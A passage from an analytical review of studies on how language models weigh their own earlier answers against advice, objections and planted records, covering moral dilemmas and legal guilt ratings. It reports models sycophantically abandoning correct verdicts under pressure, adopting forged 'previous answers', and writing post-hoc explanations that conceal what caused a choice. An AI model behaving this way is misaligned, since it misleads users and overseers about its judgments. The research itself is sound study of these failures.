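The first row is the strangest, because the opinion of an adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss and should have no effect. The change was also abrupt. Gemma nearly always gave in below these levels and soon stopped doing so above them.

The prompt gave the adviser's answer, for example, "a 70% chance of being correct", and this wording may explain part of the overreaction. A model that took the figure literally and ignored its own opinion would give its first answer a probability of 0.30 after opposing advice, close to the 0.37 in the table. But that model would also lower its confidence from 0.80 to 0.70 after agreeing advice, whereas Gemma's confidence rose. A literal reading therefore can't explain both results, though it could have contributed to the larger one, the response to opposing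 advice.

### What the control experiments rule out

The simplest explanation for the choice-supportive bias is that Gemma copies the letter in its earlier reply instead of answering the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two two-digit numbers was even, a task it always gets right. In some trials, they replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma changed these wrong answers 74.5% of the time and its own correct answers 8.8% of the time, whereas pure copying would have preserved both equally often.

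This rules out blind copying, but not a mild tendency to repeat a visible letter. Such a tendency is unlikely to determine the answer when an even number is in plain sight, but it could on a latitude question where the model is unsure. It would also look like confidence, because the researchers measured confidence as the probability of producing that letter.

Another possible explanation is that text in the context outweighs what the model learned in training. In the main experiment, the visible answer was in the context and the latitudes were not. To test this explanation, the researchers invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed all their latitudes in the prompt. Gemma was right 76% of the time, about as often as with real cities. It changed 17.2% of its answers when they were visible and 33.2% when they were hidden. The paper is inconsistent about whether this gap is significantly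 smaller than the original one. The main text says it isn't, but a caption in the supplement says it is. Either way, most of the bias remained when the facts were also in the context.

In the last control, the researchers told Gemma that the first answer had come from another language model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. The final answer differed from the first in 33.2% of trials when the first was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, which isn't a significant difference. So the bias isn't just *anchoring*, in which any visible answer pulls the next one towards it.

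Gemma was influenced by its own earlier answer but not by another model's, which is nearly the reverse of what an ideal observer would do. An ideal observer would give some weight to an answer from a model about as capable as Gemma, because that answer is new information, and no weight to Gemma's own earlier answer.

However, the attribution control is flawed because its prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, a warning that the main experiment didn't attach to Gemma's own answers. Gemma might have discounted its own answer too if it had come with the same warning.

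In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked models how confident they were in each option of four-option questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. They put the option either in the model's own turn, as if the model had given that answer, or in the user's message. Six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families were more confident when the answer was in their own turn. The average difference was 0.16 when the researchers measured the probability of the word "true", 0.18 when the models stated a percentage, and 0.27 when they chose a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the differences were 0.08, 0.11 and 0.22.

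Only one of the four options can be right, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. When each option appeared in the user's message, the total was already too high, at 135% to 243% depending on the method. When each appeared in the model's own turn, as if the model had given that answer, the total was 198% to 315%.

Presenting an answer as the model's own is enough to raise the model's confidence in it. The researchers forged all the answers, so the extra confidence can't come from a model having picked the option it already preferred. The name "choice-supportive" is therefore slightly misleading, because the model made no choice. Sycophancy doesn't explain the result either, since a model that deferred to its user would be more confident in the user's answers.

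The size of the effect varied widely. With stated percentages, it was 0.35 for the larger Qwen model and 0.015 for the larger Llama model. The effect also appeared with arithmetic problems and questions about popular misconceptions. All of these have checkable answers, so the results don't establish whether attribution matters as much in moral dilemmas.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving the model's answer into the user's message before asking how sure the model is. On MMLU, this simple change reduced the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy by 10 to 26 percentage points, depending on the method.

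Cummins and colleagues found that GPT-4o's ratings of Putin followed an essay's opinion whether the model or the user had supplied it. Their results and the ones above could both be right, despite the apparent conflict, because an essay contains reasons, which can influence a reader regardless of who wrote them, while a bare answer letter can influence a model only through its source. An essay that a model wrote itself might influence it through both its reasons and its source.

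### Why would a model trust its own answer?

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the visible answer stands in for the evidence that produced it. People can reasonably rely on their past decisions in the same way. Someone who chose a pension plan ten years ago and has forgotten why may still assume they had good reasons.

This assumption adds nothing for Gemma, which answered at once and could judge the whole question again. OpenAI's o1-preview, another model in the study, by contrast works through a problem at length before answering, and the second prompt included its answer but not its reasoning. It changed its answer 18.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 42.6% of the time when it was hidden. Because the visible answer was all that remained of the earlier reasoning, keeping it more often may have been partly justified. The same could be true of many current models.

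The other explanation, which also applies to the Putin essays, is that the model has learned from human writing that people usually stand by what they have just said. Neither explanation requires the model to care about consistency, and these experiments can't distinguish between them.

### Stubborn and easily moved

Seeing its earlier answer made Gemma too confident, and opposing advice made it lose too much confidence. Because both effects can occur in the same conversation, a model can seem too reluctant to change its answer at one point and too willing at another. The table shows how the relative strength of the two effects differed among the models. GPT-4o and o1-preview answered a harder version of the latitude task, with options much closer together, and OpenAI's system didn't provide the probabilities for o1-preview.

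| Model | Switched after opposing advice, answer hidden | Same, answer visible | Confidence added by visibility | Overreaction to opposing advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% | 39.2% | 0.21 | 2.58 times |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% | 39.2% | 0.20 | 3.40 times |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% | 83.8% | 0.14 | 2.44 times |
| o1-preview | 81.8% | 36.2% | – | – |

GPT-4o shows the contrast most clearly. Without advice, it changed 35.2% of its answers when they were hidden but only 0.7% when they were visible. When an adviser disagreed, it changed 83.8% of its visible answers, nearly the same share as when they were hidden.

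In the larger Gemma model, the two errors happened to cancel when its answer was visible and the adviser disagreed. Its average confidence was then within 0.01 of the ideal, so testing only that situation would have made the model look well calibrated. In the same situation, GPT-4o's confidence was 0.25 too low, and the smaller Gemma's was 0.09 too high.

A fifth model, from DeepSeek, changed its answers more often when the adviser agreed with it than when the adviser disagreed, so the researchers left it out of the later analyses. The model was weak and apparently couldn't follow the advice, so its results provide little evidence about the bias.

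The pattern extends beyond questions about latitudes. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's answers on four-option trivia questions, using Gemma's starting confidence, the advice, and whether the first answer was visible. The same fitted model closely predicted Gemma's behaviour on a set of maths problems. A version of the study was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026.

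Sycophancy may explain some of the overreaction to disagreement. Chatbot developers train their models on human ratings, which can reward giving in, and here the prompt included a reminder that the model could change its answer. The researchers doubt that sycophancy explains all of it, because a sycophantic model should also overreact to agreement, and Gemma barely did. That argument isn't very strong, because sycophancy could make a model give in to objections without making it react to agreement.

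Gemma's near-normal reaction to agreeing advice counts against *confirmation bias*, the habit of giving extra weight to evidence that supports one's existing view. But the researchers could measure this reaction properly only when the first answer was hidden. When it was visible, confidence was mostly above 0.9 before the advice arrived, so agreement had little room to raise it.

The most important question for a comparison with the Quest students, whose ratings of the *arguments* also shifted, remains open. For Gemma to show a similar effect, seeing its earlier answer would have to reduce the weight it gives to opposing advice, as well as raise its confidence. The study's two estimates of this effect conflict. In one, Gemma's overreaction to opposing advice falls from 2.58 to 2.0 times the ideal when the answer is visible. In the other, a regression, opposing advice counts for more when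 the answer is visible, lowering confidence by 0.58 compared with 0.41 when it is hidden. Both estimates first subtract an average boost for visibility, which is a crude correction when many scores are near the top of the scale.

### Challenged verdicts in newer models

*Ask Again, Then Fail* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reported that the models of the time often wavered when a user asked a follow-up question, even if their first answer had been correct. Newer models still do this, at least on hard cases.

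*Jagged Judges* (2026), from researchers at Meta, describes a stress test called the Wiggle Framework. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged questions such as whether a prompt was harmful, whether a remark was toxic, or whether a person or an AI had written a passage. The researchers then repeated the question, raised scripted objections, or had another model argue against the verdict for up to ten turns and adapt its arguments along the way.

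Repeating the question, with or without trivial changes, altered only 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. Objections changed far more. When the user falsely claimed that three independent reviewers disagreed, between 25% (toxic remarks) and 71% (spotting AI-written text) of yes-or-no verdicts changed. The adaptive persuader changed between 62% and 91%, depending on the task. In a separate count of verdicts at the tenth turn, it had changed 54.5% of yes-or-no verdicts and 44.5% of ratings on a five-point scale.

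How consistently a model answered a repeated question poorly predicted how consistent it would be under pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus gave the most consistent verdicts when researchers only repeated the question, changing 2% of them, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure. A company that tests a model only by asking each question twice would miss how often it changes its verdicts under pressure.

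Where the correct answer was known, 56% to 63% of the changes after scripted objections went from right to wrong, as did 70% of those under the adaptive persuader, so the objections made the verdicts less accurate. The paper concludes that a tendency to give in overpowers honest reassessment. But without the models' initial accuracy, we can't tell how well they recognised which verdicts deserved to change, because a judge that starts out right 60% of the time and changes verdicts at random will also go from right to wrong in 60% of its changes.

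These rates are also higher than an ordinary user would see, because the researchers chose borderline cases. On an unselected sample from one of the safety tasks, the share of verdicts changed by scripted objections was 5 to 13 percentage points lower, though the adaptive persuader was just as effective. The study had no human comparison group, and people might waver on borderline cases too.

The models could always see their own earlier verdicts in this test, so it doesn't measure how much seeing a verdict helped a model resist changing it. The results do fit Kumaran and colleagues' finding that models change an answer more readily when they have low confidence in it. Verdicts changed more often on cases where the nine models had initially disagreed, which are presumably the cases they were least certain about.

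The claim a model is defending also matters. Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*, had four models rate their agreement with 12 health claims, then reminded each model of its rating and reasons and presented a claim that contradicted them. Its source ranged from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization, and its evidence from a pilot study of 24 people to a large randomised trial. Four of the original claims were plainly false, such as one that 5G signals break the bonds in human DNA. Others overstated a real effect or stated a reasonable point too absolutely, such as a claim that walking 10,000 steps a day has no benefit beyond 7,500.

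By the researchers' main measure, the models hardly moved on the plainly false claims and moved further on most of the others. That measure divides the change in rating by the strength of the challenge, which is the source's level (1 to 4) multiplied by the evidence's level (1 to 4). A two-point change after a World Health Organization report of a randomised trial therefore scores only 2/16, or 0.125. In raw ratings, World Health Organization backing moved the models one to two points towards the false claims on a seven-point scale, so "near-immune" is too strong a description.

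It is also unclear whether the models should have stood firm. If the World Health Organization really announced such a trial, a sensible person would reconsider, and softening an absolute claim in response to contrary evidence is often right. Qi and Lerman describe this as resolving "cognitive dissonance", but they use the phrase for any conflict between a model's earlier output and new input. They didn't run a version without the earlier rating, so the study can't show what effect the commitment itself had.

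Internal uncertainty was only weakly related to how far the models moved. In Qwen3.5, the movement correlated with the gap between stated and internal confidence, and in Llama 3.3, it correlated with the change in internal uncertainty. Both correlations were below 0.2, so each accounts for less than 4% of the variation.

### Recording the evidence before the challenge

If a model overreacts to objections and relies on its own earlier text, the right kind of earlier text might make it overreact less. Bui (2026), in *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, tested this with five of Google's Gemini models. Before reading the user's reply, the model privately listed its main claims, the checks that supported each one, and its confidence in them. It then consulted this list when the user complained.

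The table shows how often mistaken criticism led a model to spoil correct work, with and without the list. The exam questions come from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems.

| Gemini model | Code review, no list | Code review, with list | Exam answers, no list | Exam answers, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.4% | 0.0% | 70.2% | 14.9% |
| 3.5 Flash | 22.6% | 0.2% | 66.2% | 22.5% |
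| 3.6 Flash | 13.2% | 0.0% | 35.0% | 12.5% |
| 3.8 Flash | 12.7% | 0.0% | 20.0% | 6.2% |
| 4.0 Argon | 8.9% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 6.2% |

Newer models resisted mistaken criticism much better even without the list, so the overreaction that Kumaran and colleagues measured in 2025 may be shrinking, at least in this model family.

Most of the benefit disappeared when the model wrote the same kind of list after reading the complaint, apparently because the complaint had already influenced how it judged its own checks. Simply telling a model to stand firm also reduced mistaken reversals, but only by making it reject valid corrections too.

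The list may have the same drawback to a lesser degree. When using it, Gemini 3.8 Flash abandoned far fewer correct exam answers, but its final accuracy stayed at 58.8%, which suggests it also accepted fewer valid corrections. In long coding sessions, Bui found that writing a list at every turn could commit the model to an unfinished draft too early. For those sessions, the model wrote a list only when its confidence was below 0.9.

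## Earlier positions attributed to the model or to someone else

Kumaran and colleagues found that Gemma held on to a visible answer when the prompt presented it as Gemma's own, but not when the prompt credited it to another model. Their questions had right answers. A claim about what a model said before might influence it more on moral dilemmas, which often have no right answer. Wang and Koch (2026) tested this in *Beyond Sycophancy* by giving eight models false records of their own moral judgments.

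### Planted answers to moral dilemmas

Wang and Koch used 78 dilemmas on subjects such as trolley problems, punishment, privacy and everyday social life. In one, the model must choose whether a scarce hospital bed in a pandemic should go to a single young adult or a middle-aged parent of three. It replies with a digit from 1 (strongly prefer the young adult) to 7 (strongly prefer the parent). The researchers read the probability of each digit directly or, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, estimated it from 20 repeats of each question.

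They first found each model's usual answer, the digit to which it gave the highest probability. They then repeated the dilemma in a fresh prompt, adding a line that mentioned a different digit. If the usual answer was 5, the line might be "Note that your previous answer to this question was: 3." Other versions attributed the 3 to the user or to another AI assistant. An "instruction" version told the model to consider position 3 and evaluate it carefully, and a "suggestion" version mentioned that some people thought position 3 might be reasonable.

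Wang and Koch call a model "committed" if the planted digit ends up more probable than the usual one:

$$P_{\text{after}}(\text{planted}) > P_{\text{after}}(\text{usual})$$

A model can count as committed to the planted digit even if it gives another digit a higher probability. For example, if the planted digit is 3, a model that ends up with a probability of 0.50 on 4, 0.30 on 3 and 0.20 on 5 counts as committed to 3. "Adopted" is a better word than "committed" here, because the model hasn't necessarily stated anything. The table shows how often each model adopted the planted digit.

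| Model | "Your previous answer" | The user's | Another AI's | Suggestion | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 91% | 44% | 17% | 29% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 80% | 61% | 49% | 36% | 55% |
| Qwen-2.5 (7B) | 100% | 100% | 61% | 47% | 90% |
| Phi-4 | 18% | 18% | 10% | 30% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13% | 11% | 8% | 7% | 85% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 20% | 14% | 10% | 9% | 53% |
| Qwen-3.7-Max | 41% | 13% | 14% | 28% | 73% |
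| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 12% | 7% | 6% | 54% |

Every model adopted the digit more often when it was attributed to the model itself than when it was attributed to another AI, though the gap ranged from 74 percentage points in GPT-4o to 5 in GPT-5.4. No model preferred an answer attributed to the user over one attributed to itself, so sycophancy doesn't explain the pattern.

Unlike Gemma's preference for its own answers about latitudes, this preference isn't clearly a mistake. If a moral question partly asks what you value, your own earlier answer is better evidence of that than a stranger's. A model with no other record of its views could reasonably give some weight to an earlier answer attributed to it.

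The last column is harder to explain by commitment. In Phi-4 and the four newest models, asking the model to consider the digit worked far better than telling it that the digit was its own earlier answer. The model had to start its reply with a digit and then justify it. When told to evaluate position 3, it may have written "3" because that was the position it had to discuss. These models seem to be influenced more by instructions than by the need to stay consistent with an answer attributed to them.

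Wang and Koch conclude that the "your previous answer" line has a large effect in older models and a much weaker one in newer models. Some of that difference may come from the digits they planted. According to their appendix, they planted only digits that the model had originally given a probability above 0.0001. Judging by the trial counts, they seem to have applied this restriction to GPT-4o (about 145 trials per condition) but not to GPT-5.4 (468, exactly enough for all six alternatives in all 78 dilemmas). If so, the answers planted for GPT-4o were mainly ones it had already given some probability, while those planted for GPT-5.4 included ones it had practically ruled out. This doesn't affect comparisons between labels within one model, which matter most here.

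To find out which words in the line cause the effect, the researchers also used 20 of the dilemmas to compare the full line with versions that lacked "Note that", "your", or both. The version without either was "An earlier response to this question was: 3." Adding "your" to it raised adoption from 10.8% to 24.2% in GPT-4o and from 10.0% to 35.8% in Qwen-3.7-Max, but made little difference in the other two models tested, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini.

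They also report that GPT-4o needs both "Note that" and "your", because the full line produced 80.6% adoption. But that figure comes from only 31 trials, compared with 120 for the shorter lines. If the 31 trials used only digits that were already plausible answers for GPT-4o, the choice of digits could explain much of the increase.

### Does the planted answer survive an objection?

After each trial, Wang and Koch made a separate second call to the model, repeating the dilemma and the planted line and then adding a short argument for the model's usual answer. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max still favoured the planted digit over their usual one in 26% to 31% of the trials in which they had adopted it. Phi-4 did so in 42%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 47% and Qwen-2.5 in 86%.

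By Wang and Koch's own figures, an objection of a sentence or two undid the planted answer more than half the time in seven of the eight models. They call these commitments "remarkably durable" and write that the objection dislodged them in only a minority of cases, which is true only of Qwen-2.5.

They also interpret the remaining cases as a model defending a position "simply because it committed to it a round earlier". But the second call didn't include the model's first reply, so the model had no record of its choice or justification. It received only the planted line again, now with an argument against it. The result therefore shows that the line can still have some influence when there is an objection, but not whether adopting a position makes a model defend it. To test that, the researchers would have to keep the model's reply in the context in some trials and delete it in others.

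They also conclude that the label affects whether a model adopts a position but not whether it keeps it. After the objection, GPT-4o kept about 24% of the digits it had adopted, whether the line had credited them to the model, the user or another AI. But a digit that GPT-4o adopted on another AI's word was probably one it found easy to accept, so the groups contain different dilemmas. The paper is also unclear about what the second call contained. The main text describes it as repeating the line from the first call, while the appendix describes it as identical across conditions. If every second call used the words "your previous answer", the matching rates are unsurprising.

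### Distance and group pressure

Wang and Koch's other two studies are less directly about commitment. In one, they reminded the model of its actual usual answer and gave it a short argument for a different digit. Most models moved readily towards digits close to their own and much less towards distant ones. GPT-5.4's average answer moved 47% of the way to a digit one or two steps away and 13% of the way to a digit four or more steps away. DeepSeek-V3.2 did the opposite, moving 4% of the way to near digits and 28% of the way to far ones.

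In every model but Phi-4, a digit planted as the model's earlier answer gained less probability the further it was from the usual answer, so labelling a position as the model's own isn't always enough to make the model adopt it. Every prompt with an argument also included a reminder of the model's real answer, so the study can't show whether the reminder made the model less likely to change that answer.

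The researchers found no consistent effect of distance on 17 factual questions in the four models they tested, and they conclude that the pattern is specific to moral judgment. It is just as likely to be specific to uncertain judgment, because they kept only questions that all four models already answered correctly with a probability of at least 0.7. Qwen-3.7-Max's answers didn't shift at all. The middle of the scale also means little when one of the two answers is true. Hard factual questions would make a fairer comparison.

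In the last study, Wang and Koch put each model in a discussion with three copies of itself, which argued for assigned positions. The model had given the first answer itself, and its statement stayed in view with the label "you". On average, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.7-Max became more confident of their first answer even when two of the three copies opposed it. When all three opposed it, these models' confidence in that answer fell below 50% in 41.5% of trials, compared with 91.5% for Phi-4 and Qwen-2.5. The rise in confidence despite majority opposition resembles what Gemma did when it could see its earlier answer. But Wang and Koch never hid the first statement or credited it to someone else, so the arguments of the one copy that supported it could also explain the rise.

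### An objection labelled as the model's own

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) had seven models write arguments for wrong answers to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. In a new session, each model answered the same questions. Whenever it was right, the researchers showed it one of its arguments for a wrong option and asked again. They did this with and without a note saying that the model had produced the reasoning in an earlier session, when asked the same question.

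| Model | Correct answers reversed, no note | With the note | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.3% | 97.8% | +0.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.8% | 80.4% | +4.6 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 64.3% | 83.0% | +18.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 39.3% | 54.3% | +15.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% | +7.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.0% | 24.0% | +0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 17.5% | 20.3% | +2.9 |

The note increased reversals in every model, by 7.1 points on average. The arguments had a much larger effect, reversing 48.7% of correct answers on average without any label. This fits what Cummins and colleagues found for the Putin essays.

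The models don't seem to have recognised and favoured their own writing. Nikeghbal and colleagues gave them ten-sentence arguments by other models without telling them so, and these arguments reversed 48.6% of answers, compared with 50.2% for a model's own. So the extra reversals came from the note.

The note was true but misleading. It suggested that the model had sincerely reached a different answer, but the model had written the argument because it was told to, under rules that banned even words like "however". Someone who learns that they answered B yesterday and A today has a reason to be less sure of A, so some extra reversals may be sensible. The study also lacks a version that credits the argument to another model, so we can't rule out that naming any source would have made the argument more persuasive than leaving it anonymous.

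Averaged over all models and conditions, arguments reversed 80.8% of correct answers about moral disputes, the highest rate among the 57 subjects, and 20.9% in elementary mathematics, the lowest. This suggests that one-sided arguments easily overturn a model's moral answers, although these moral questions, unlike Wang and Koch's dilemmas, have official answers.

### Does the label add weight in both directions?

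Models may give extra weight to words labelled as their own, whichever side those words support, which would explain most of these results. A model would then hold on to its current answer more firmly when the words support it and be more likely to reverse it when they oppose it.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, provide some of the best evidence for this. They had ten recent models each choose 20 ingredients for a story from a list of 200 prewritten descriptions of characters, settings, events and styles. The models then acted as judges, rating the selections on seven-point scales for qualities such as originality and coherence. Since the models only chose from a list, there was no writing style to recognise. The researchers paired selections by the judge with selections by other models that the judge had rated almost equally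 without labels. They labelled each selection as the judge's own or as another language model's, sometimes falsely.

The label "your own" raised ratings by 0.43 points compared with "another language model", while the true source made no detectable difference (0.02 points). All ten models gave higher ratings under their own label, but for different reasons. Compared with its ratings without labels, Claude Opus 4.7 rated work higher when it was labelled as its own and about the same when it was labelled as another model's. GPT-5.5 rated work lower when it was labelled as another model's and no higher when it was labelled as its own. An apparent preference for a model's own answers can therefore come from marking down other models' answers. For Qwen-3.7-Max, at least, the planted-answer results look like a bonus for its own answers, because on the 20 dilemmas it adopted 10.0% of the planted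 digits both when the line credited another AI and when it named nobody.

The bonus doesn't apply to every criterion. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised novelty ratings by 0.24 points on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility ratings by 0.12.

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had copies of the same model debate questions from four standard tests. Each copy saw its own previous answer and another copy's, labelled as such. When the two answers disagreed, the labels shifted models towards the other copy's answer in 18 of 20 combinations of model and test. This is evidence against the simple explanation that models favour answers labelled as their own.

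One of their models, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, was also in Wang and Koch's study, where it adopted every planted answer labelled as its own but only 61% of those labelled as another AI's. In the debates on medical questions, it switched to the other copy's answer 71% of the time and kept its own 27% of the time. Without the labels, it switched 50% of the time and kept its own answer 47% of the time. Labelling an answer as the model's own therefore made the model more likely to choose it in Wang and Koch's study but less likely to in the debates.

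The purpose of the conversation may explain the reversal. In a debate, people are supposed to respond to the other side rather than just repeat themselves. Someone who reminds you of your previous answer and asks the question again may expect you to be consistent. A model that has learned how people behave in each situation would treat its own words differently in each. On this view, labeling a position as the model's own has no fixed effect, and "extra weight whichever way it points" describes what happens with one common kind of prompt.

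Telling a model that some words are its own is also different from putting them in its own turn. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed the same mistakes, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message or at the start of the model's reply. A model that corrected 80% of the mistakes in the user's message and 28% of those in its own reply would have a "blind spot" of 1 − 0.28/0.80, or 65%. The average blind spot across 14 models was 64.5%.

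The blind spot may partly be a failure to stop and check, rather than trust in one's own words. In one condition the model responds to a message, and in the other it continues a reply it has apparently already begun. Adding "Wait" after the mistake shrank the blind spot by 89.3% without changing who the mistake was attributed to. Tsui therefore claims only an effect of conversational role, not of authorship. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) likewise found that telling models they had produced a piece of work hardly changed their ratings of it. Leaving the work in the models' own turn made them more lenient, especially if they really had produced it.

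### Planted answers and real verdicts

Wang and Koch planted only answers that the model didn't favour, and the prompt held no record of what the model had really said. Their results are most relevant when a product drops an old conversation and keeps a short note about it, because the note could be wrong. In an ordinary conversation, the model's real answer is still in the prompt and would contradict a false claim about it.

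*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested that situation with fifteen models. Each model chose the better of two chatbot replies and explained why. The next message calmly thanked the model for preferring the reply it had rejected, and asked what made that reply stronger. Nine models accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six in 4% to 33%. When the first turn contained only the choice and no reasons, acceptance rose in four models, most sharply in DeepSeek-R1, from 1.5% to 51.7%, while six models still almost never accepted the claim. Written reasons therefore help some models reject a false account of their verdict.

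People did much worse in Wu's version of the experiment, where fifty participants missed 91% of the swaps, although, unlike the models, they couldn't look back at their choice. In earlier studies that Wu cites, researchers secretly reversed the answers people gave about moral issues, and only a third to a half of the reversals were noticed at the time. Planted preferences can also last in people, since the choices between faces that participants wrongly believed they had made influenced their later choices.

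A planted answer doesn't come from the model's own leaning, so it can't show how strongly a model holds to a verdict it actually reached. A real verdict usually agrees with the model's leaning and often comes with reasons, both of which would help it survive an objection. It may also contain a mistake that the model can't recognise, whoever the mistake is attributed to. Models could often correct Tsui's planted mistakes when a user seemed to have made them. But when Tsui took mistakes that models had really made and left uncorrected, and presented them as someone else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, so changing the attribution wouldn't have been enough for most of them.

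A model's real choices can nonetheless strongly influence its later preferences. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model's own random sampling settled a choice and the result was left in the context. The model's later preference matched that choice about 99% of the time, and its explanations fitted whichever option had been sampled. An explanation written afterward can therefore sound convincing without revealing what caused the choice. The same caution applies to the sentences that Wang and Koch's models wrote to justify their planted digits.

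## Weighing evidence after a first judgment

In a coherence shift, people change how they rate the evidence. Experiments on language models have usually measured the final answer or the model's confidence in it instead. A few come closer to measuring this shift by asking the model for a judgment halfway through a case and then giving it more to read, or by repeating a question while the facts stay the same.

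### One guilt rating or two

In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six real Polish criminal cases, simplified and translated into English. Each case began with the charges, followed by one part that suggested guilt and one that suggested innocence. The model rated the defendant from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). The researchers varied the order of these two parts and whether the model gave a rating only at the end or also between them. They ran 720 separate trials on each model and compared the results with 715 final ratings that 120 people, including Polish judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers, had given in an earlier experiment.

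The table shows the average final rating.

| | Incriminating part first: one rating | Two ratings | Change | Exonerating part first: one rating | Two ratings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.24 | +0.70 | 4.77 | 6.04 | +1.27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 4.75 | −0.04 | 5.02 | 5.35 | +0.33 |
| People | 4.54 | 4.00 | −0.54 | 5.38 | 5.77 | +0.39 |

If a judge, human or machine, sticks to its first rating, a high rating after the incriminating part should make the final rating higher than it would have been without a first rating, and a low rating after the exonerating part should make it lower. The first "change" column should then show a rise and the second a fall. GPT-4o's ratings rose in both columns, GPT-5.2's barely moved in the first and rose in the second, and people's fell in the first and rose in the second.

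In GPT-4o, GPT-5.2 and people, the extra rating gave more influence to whichever part came last. With one rating, putting the incriminating part last raised guilt by 1.23 points in GPT-4o, 0.23 in GPT-5.2 and 0.84 in people. With two ratings, it raised guilt by 1.80, 0.60 and 1.77 points. GPT-4o was unusual in that the extra rating also raised its guilt ratings by about one point on average, whichever part it read first. Bessis and colleagues call GPT-4o's pattern a "measurement bias" and describe it as different in kind from the human one. But the extra rating increased the effect of order in both GPT-4o and people, and a test of whether that increase varied among the two models and the people found no significant difference (p = 0.35).

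The individual changes are reported to two decimal places but are less precise than that. Based on the published spreads, each has a standard error of about a quarter of a point for the models and 0.3 for people, partly because some cases look much guiltier than others and the groups contained slightly different mixes of cases. GPT-4o's rises are far too large to be due to chance. I would not put much weight on GPT-5.2's −0.04 or +0.33 alone, but the difference between its two orders was clearly significant after the analysis adjusted for the case.

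### Why might an extra rating matter?

Bessis and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may be anchoring on its own earlier output, but they note that answering any question halfway through might have the same effect. They propose replacing the first guilt rating with a neutral question. This would also control for the way the extra rating splits the evidence in two. The second part reaches the model as a new message, which alone could give the later evidence more influence. Another useful control would keep the guilt question but blank out the answer, as Kumaran and colleagues did with questions about latitudes. If the extra point of guilt remained, the visible number could not be its cause.

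An intermediate rating is also a summary, and models can respond to a summary very differently from the evidence it summarises. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, showed nine models either a record of coin tosses or only the numbers of heads and tails. They then added new tosses and measured how many tosses' worth of evidence the model treated its earlier belief as being. An ideal observer with no initial opinion about the coin, who has seen $k$ heads in $n$ tosses, expects heads next with probability

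$$p = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

and doesn't care whether the tosses came as a list or a count. After 48 heads in 64 tosses, $p$ is 0.74. If the next 16 tosses include only 4 heads, it should fall to 0.65. But across the nine models, 64 tosses counted as anything from 20 to 53 when listed, and from 9 to 151 when summarised. In this example, a model that treated the summary as 9 tosses would drop to 0.44, and one that treated it as 151 would drop only to 0.70.

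A summary can therefore make new evidence count for more or for less, depending on the model. This might explain why the extra rating affected GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 so differently, though the comparison is loose because in the criminal cases the first half of the evidence was still in the context alongside the rating. When the models in Li and colleagues' study reasoned first and wrote out the counts, 64 tosses had the weight of 58 to 67 tosses in either form, close to the correct figure. Their answers followed the written count even when it was wrong.

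Bessis and colleagues also tried telling the models to act as a legal expert, to take their time and reason carefully, or to be prepared to justify the verdict from details of the case. For GPT-4o, the careful-reasoning instruction reduced the effect of evidence order by 0.32 points, from about 1.5, and no instruction reliably changed the effect of the extra rating. For GPT-5.2, the justification instruction nearly doubled the effect of evidence order, adding 0.39 points. The justification and legal-expert instructions also increased the effect of the extra rating, by 0.23 and 0.16 points respectively. None of the instructions asked the models to write out their reasoning, because that would have added more intermediate judgments.

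The study analyses only final guilt ratings, so it does not show whether the models viewed any piece of evidence differently. A model might give a higher guilt rating because it now judges the alibi to be weaker, which would resemble a coherence shift, or it might raise the rating without reassessing any evidence.

### Reading the evidence correctly and keeping the verdict

Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, asked about the evidence and the verdict separately. Their puzzles use general rules with exceptions, such as "birds fly, but penguins don't", but with made-up words in place of real animals to keep the model from relying on prior knowledge. After each new fact, the researchers asked the model whether a conclusion still held. In the puzzles about default rules, they then asked whether the fact strengthened, weakened or didn't affect the conclusion.

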